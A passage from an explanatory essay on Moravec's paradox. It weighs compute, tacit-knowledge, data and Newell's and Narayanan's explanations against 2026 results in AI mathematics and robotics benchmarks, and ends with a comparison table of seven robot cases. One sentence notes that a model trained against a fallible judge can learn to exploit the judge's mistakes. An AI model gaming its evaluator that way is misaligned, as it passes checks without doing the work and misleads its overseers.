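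Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This scaling is rough, since the retina's dimensions in the same chapter imply only a ratio above about 30,000.

Moravec's estimate also rose over the years. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he first got 10¹² by counting switching operations in the brain, then 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina by neuron count, and finally 10¹⁴ by scaling by volume. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that level by about 2030.

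Erdil estimates the brain's computing power from its roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. One H100, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2022, has similar raw power. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of this range, so computers as powerful as he thought necessary have been on sale for years.

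Computation does not seem to be the main obstacle to handling objects. If it were, a robot connected to a data centre should now handle them about as well as a person, but GPT-6 Astra, running on such hardware, never got a plug into a socket. Slow responses explain some failures on real robots, but not the failures in simulation that left mugs on the table, because the simulation's clock stopped while Astra computed.

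John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, objected to the argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well. *Robot Predictions Evolution* reports his joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

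McCarthy was right that speed alone was not enough, but he was probably wrong that the computers of the time were adequate. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, does about 4 billion multiplications for each picture. AI researchers' computers in 1976 ran about a million instructions per second, so one picture would have taken over an hour. Computing power therefore helps explain when machines gained some skills. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but object recognition improved sharply only when they began training networks on graphics processors. Researchers later used the same kind of processor to simulate thousands of robots learning to walk.

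Moravec based his other assumption, that reasoning needs little computation, on programs for tasks like checkers, but it has not held for reasoning in general. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30, and that the leading AI systems of 2024 used more computation than the brain, both in training and when running.

### Skills nobody can describe

Minsky blamed the paradox on a lack of self-knowledge, writing in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a similar point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had replaced people in routine work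 that someone could write down as rules, but not in cleaning or persuading.

Physical Intelligence applies the argument to robots. An expert violinist can't teach someone to play just by explaining how, because the student has to practise. A robot is worse off than the student, since an instruction such as "pick up the knife" is no use to a machine that can't yet pick things up.

The limits of introspection explain well why programmers failed to write down everyday physics in projects such as Cyc. They explain less about robots, because engineers don't have to rely on introspection. People who stumble don't calculate where to put a foot, but engineers used physics to derive a formula for it, based on speed and the height of the centre of mass. By 2017 they had built a robot that could do a backflip.

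A machine can learn a skill that nobody can describe if it has enough examples. Most people can't state the grammar of their own language, but they follow it when they write, so language models could learn it from text. Mathematicians can't say where a promising idea comes from either, and Autor listed problem-solving and intuition among the things computers would struggle with. If tasks were hard to automate because people aren't aware of how they do them, finding a hard proof should be about as difficult to automate as clearing a table, but AI systems got much better at proofs first.

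### Missing data

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to missing data. Machines can learn skills that programmers can't write down, but only if somebody has recorded enough examples, and the web has few examples of arm movements. The company considers it impractical to collect huge amounts of data for every task, so it wants a set of behaviours varied enough for a robot to learn each new task from a few examples.

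The history of language models makes this plausible. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares Google's RT-2, from July 2023, with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person nearly 1,500 years to read without a break. At its current pace, Figure's Index adds nearly 1,500 years of recordings in less than nine months, although an hour of video and an hour of reading don't teach the same amount.

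The claim has two problems. First, robots learned to walk from hardly any recordings by practising in simulators, so "data" has to include attempts a machine generates for itself. Second, an eight-year-old is far better at chores than a robot, despite having been awake for fewer hours than Xiaomi's recordings last. Erdil infers from comparisons like this that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks. A robot company that doesn't have enough data therefore also lacks methods that could manage with less.

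Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in recommending training on robot data, since that is its business. Its own comparison still supports the recommendation, because the same recordings of the chores were nearly useless without the earlier robot training.

### Newell's myth

Some researchers reject the pattern. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called it a myth in a history of the field (Newell, 1983), five years before *Mind Children* appeared.

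His explanation is mostly about how researchers divided up the work. Between 1955 and 1965, one group described intelligence in terms of continuous quantities, such as signals in a network, and built machines that recognised letters, speech and pictures. Another wrote programs that manipulated symbols to play games, prove theorems and solve puzzles. The first group mostly settled in electrical engineering departments, while the second settled in computer science and became the AI community. By 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

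AI researchers saw what the recognition machines did as trivial compared with proving theorems. Newell wrote that this contrast led to the myth that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate, while the abilities people share with animals are very difficult.

This explains how people came to believe the idea but doesn't show whether it is false. Other parts of the chapter come closer. Newell points out that each group had chosen the task that its own tools made easiest, so neither had measured how hard the tasks were in themselves. Reasoning wasn't easy either. In the late 1960s, some researchers expected theorem-proving programs to become the core of every AI system, but within a few years it was clear that they could handle only trivial problems. Newell wrote that real mathematics seemed "as far away as ever". Recognition also turned out to involve reasoning. A 1965 program for recognising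 solid blocks had to divide the scene into parts and use information about possible shapes to infer what the scene contained.

Later developments have supported Newell's point about tools. Neural networks come from the recognition side of the split, and they now both recognise pictures and write proofs.

### The tasks nobody discusses

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan makes a different objection, that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The difficulty is choosing the sample. He divides tasks into four groups:

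| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Spotting hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely talk about tic-tac-toe because it is too easy, or about undeciphered scripts because they have made almost no progress on them. He also puts NP-complete problems in the bottom right. One example is deciding whether a round trip through many cities can stay within a given length, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Researchers mostly work on the other two groups. Soccer is a good target because people can play it, which shows that it is possible, and web search is useful enough to attract a lot of investment.

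Suppose, for example, that 1,000 tasks are easy for both people and AI, 1,000 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for AI. Then about 91 per cent of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI. But someone who hears only about the 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other would conclude that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

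This is a strong objection to the popular reading of the paradox, and it applies to the seven cases too. Researchers study cups and doors largely because they expected them to be easy, so the cases can't show how often easy tasks turn out hard, though they can show why some physical tasks are harder than others. Moravec's own claim is narrower than the popular reading. He never claimed that every task people find easy is hard for machines, so tic-tac-toe doesn't count against him.

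Narayanan also objects to that narrower claim because Moravec's examples of easy reasoning came from closed domains, where a program knows all the rules. He mentions STRIPS, a 1970s planning program that worked out how to stack blocks, and Watson, the IBM system that did well in demonstrations but disappointed in practice. Reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. He concludes that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning, and that reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

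### The mathematics of 2026

That was in January 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that determines how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Their result solved a stronger form of the problem than the solution OpenAI had released in September.

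Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathematicians had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

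It is hard to call this closed reasoning like chess, because a mathematician may introduce any definition or borrow from any field, and nobody can list the promising moves. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so the proof is not evidence that AI can do such research alone. But OpenAI published 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. So Narayanan's claim that AI can't yet reason at an expert level in scientific research is out of date, at least in mathematics.

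His explanation of the limits has held up much better than the claim itself. He suggested that AI is good at chess because it can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which are good. Mathematics is open-ended, but Lean makes it checkable, so it resembles chess in this respect. Physical tasks have no equivalent check. Checking 17 million lines of proof took a day and was conclusive, while showing that a robot is reliable at a single chore can take hundreds of hours of flawless runs.

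The divide could also move if AI becomes a good judge of arguments in ordinary language, which might make law more like chess. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. But a judge that is sometimes wrong is less useful for training than Lean, because a model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

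### False comfort about robots

Narayanan also warned that the paradox makes people complacent about robots. If movement is hard for machines, people may assume they have plenty of time to prepare for robots that can take over physical jobs. People used to say the same about vision, until deep learning suddenly made computers good at it.

This warning looked much stronger by autumn. Playground has tracked five robot benchmarks since January 2025 and counts the tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time. The share of such tasks rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent over the next three months. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in November were less than three months old. Extrapolating the previous year's pace would have greatly underestimated this rise. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, though, so this isn't yet a breakthrough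 like the one in vision.

Narayanan doesn't think people need to predict such jumps, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. The argument is weaker for robots that a language model steers over the internet, since an improved model can reach every connected arm the day it is released. But someone still has to build the arms, and even Amazon has only thousands of them.

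### The order in which the skills fell

The table compares the seven cases. The entries are judgements based on the results in each case.

| Case | Available data | Quality of simulation | Tolerance of error | Speed of feedback | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cup | Billions of warehouse picks, far fewer in kitchens | Good for shape, poor for friction and soft packets | Generous for boxes, small for a paper cup | Seconds | Boxes are routine. Vulcan gets about nine in ten attempted picks right |
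| Walking, backflips and doors | Few recordings, but almost unlimited simulated practice | Good for walking, fair for doors | A few centimetres per step, less on stairs | Under a second for a bad step | Walking and acrobatics work. Unfamiliar doors and stairs are unreliable |
| Predicting what objects will do | Over a million hours of video | Good enough to make test scenes | Large for a reach, small near a cup | Immediate for the next picture, none for force | Weak on hard test scenes in 2025. Newest language models untested |
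| Tidying an unfamiliar home | Little until 2025, now growing very fast | Poor for cloth and clutter | Moderate, as a robot can pick up a dropped toy | Minutes | Helix 2.5 finished 56 per cent of jobs |
| Robot Olympics chores | Usually under nine hours per chore, plus pretraining | Poor for sponges, socks and peanut butter | From centimetres for a towel to about a millimetre for a key | A minute or two, and cleanliness is hard to judge | Robots have done most of the first list, at about 52 per cent success |
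| Driving | Very large, except for rare situations | Fairly good, since cars should avoid contact | About 80 cm either side in a lane, but a crash can kill | Seconds for ordinary mistakes, millions of miles for rare ones | Commercial service in 15 US cities, with freeway restrictions |
| Language models controlling robots | Vast text and pictures, little movement | Good for rigid objects, poor for cloth | Centimetres for a bowl, about 1 mm for a puzzle piece | New pictures after each move, often after a long delay | About 41 per cent on one test with real arms, slow and expensive |

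The data explanation best fits the order in which machines mastered these skills, provided that data means more than recordings. If only recordings counted, walking would come near the end and predicting video near the beginning. Machines mastered a skill early when they could make or obtain a huge number of attempts and easily find out whether each was right. A chess program can do this by playing itself, and a simulated robot can do it by trying to walk and detecting when it falls. Driving comes close, because every human driver supplies examples of ordinary driving. A robot folding towels in a real room takes minutes over each attempt, and somebody may have to judge the result. Narayanan's point about checking, which he made about law, also applies to this kind of physical work.

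Video prediction fits less well. A model can immediately compare its guess with the next frame, and it has more than a million hours of video to learn from. But video shows only what happened, not what would have happened if someone had pushed harder, so this feedback leaves out much of what a robot needs. The newest models may also have already learned much more from video than the ones researchers have tested.

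How much error a task tolerates affects its difficulty for a robot, separately from data and feedback. GPT-6 Astra nearly always succeeded with the block and rarely with the puzzle piece, though it had the same training, cameras and arms for both, so neither data nor feedback explains the gap. Evolution explains why the order of difficulty surprises people, who inherit so much of their skill with their hands that they can't feel how much there is to learn.

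If this account is right, robots should learn to load an unfamiliar dishwasher reliably before they can do the same with a basket of laundry, because simulators model rigid dishes much better than clothes. A four-year-old would probably find the laundry easier. In the Artificial Analysis tests, language models did poorly at both tasks, putting very few dishes in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine.
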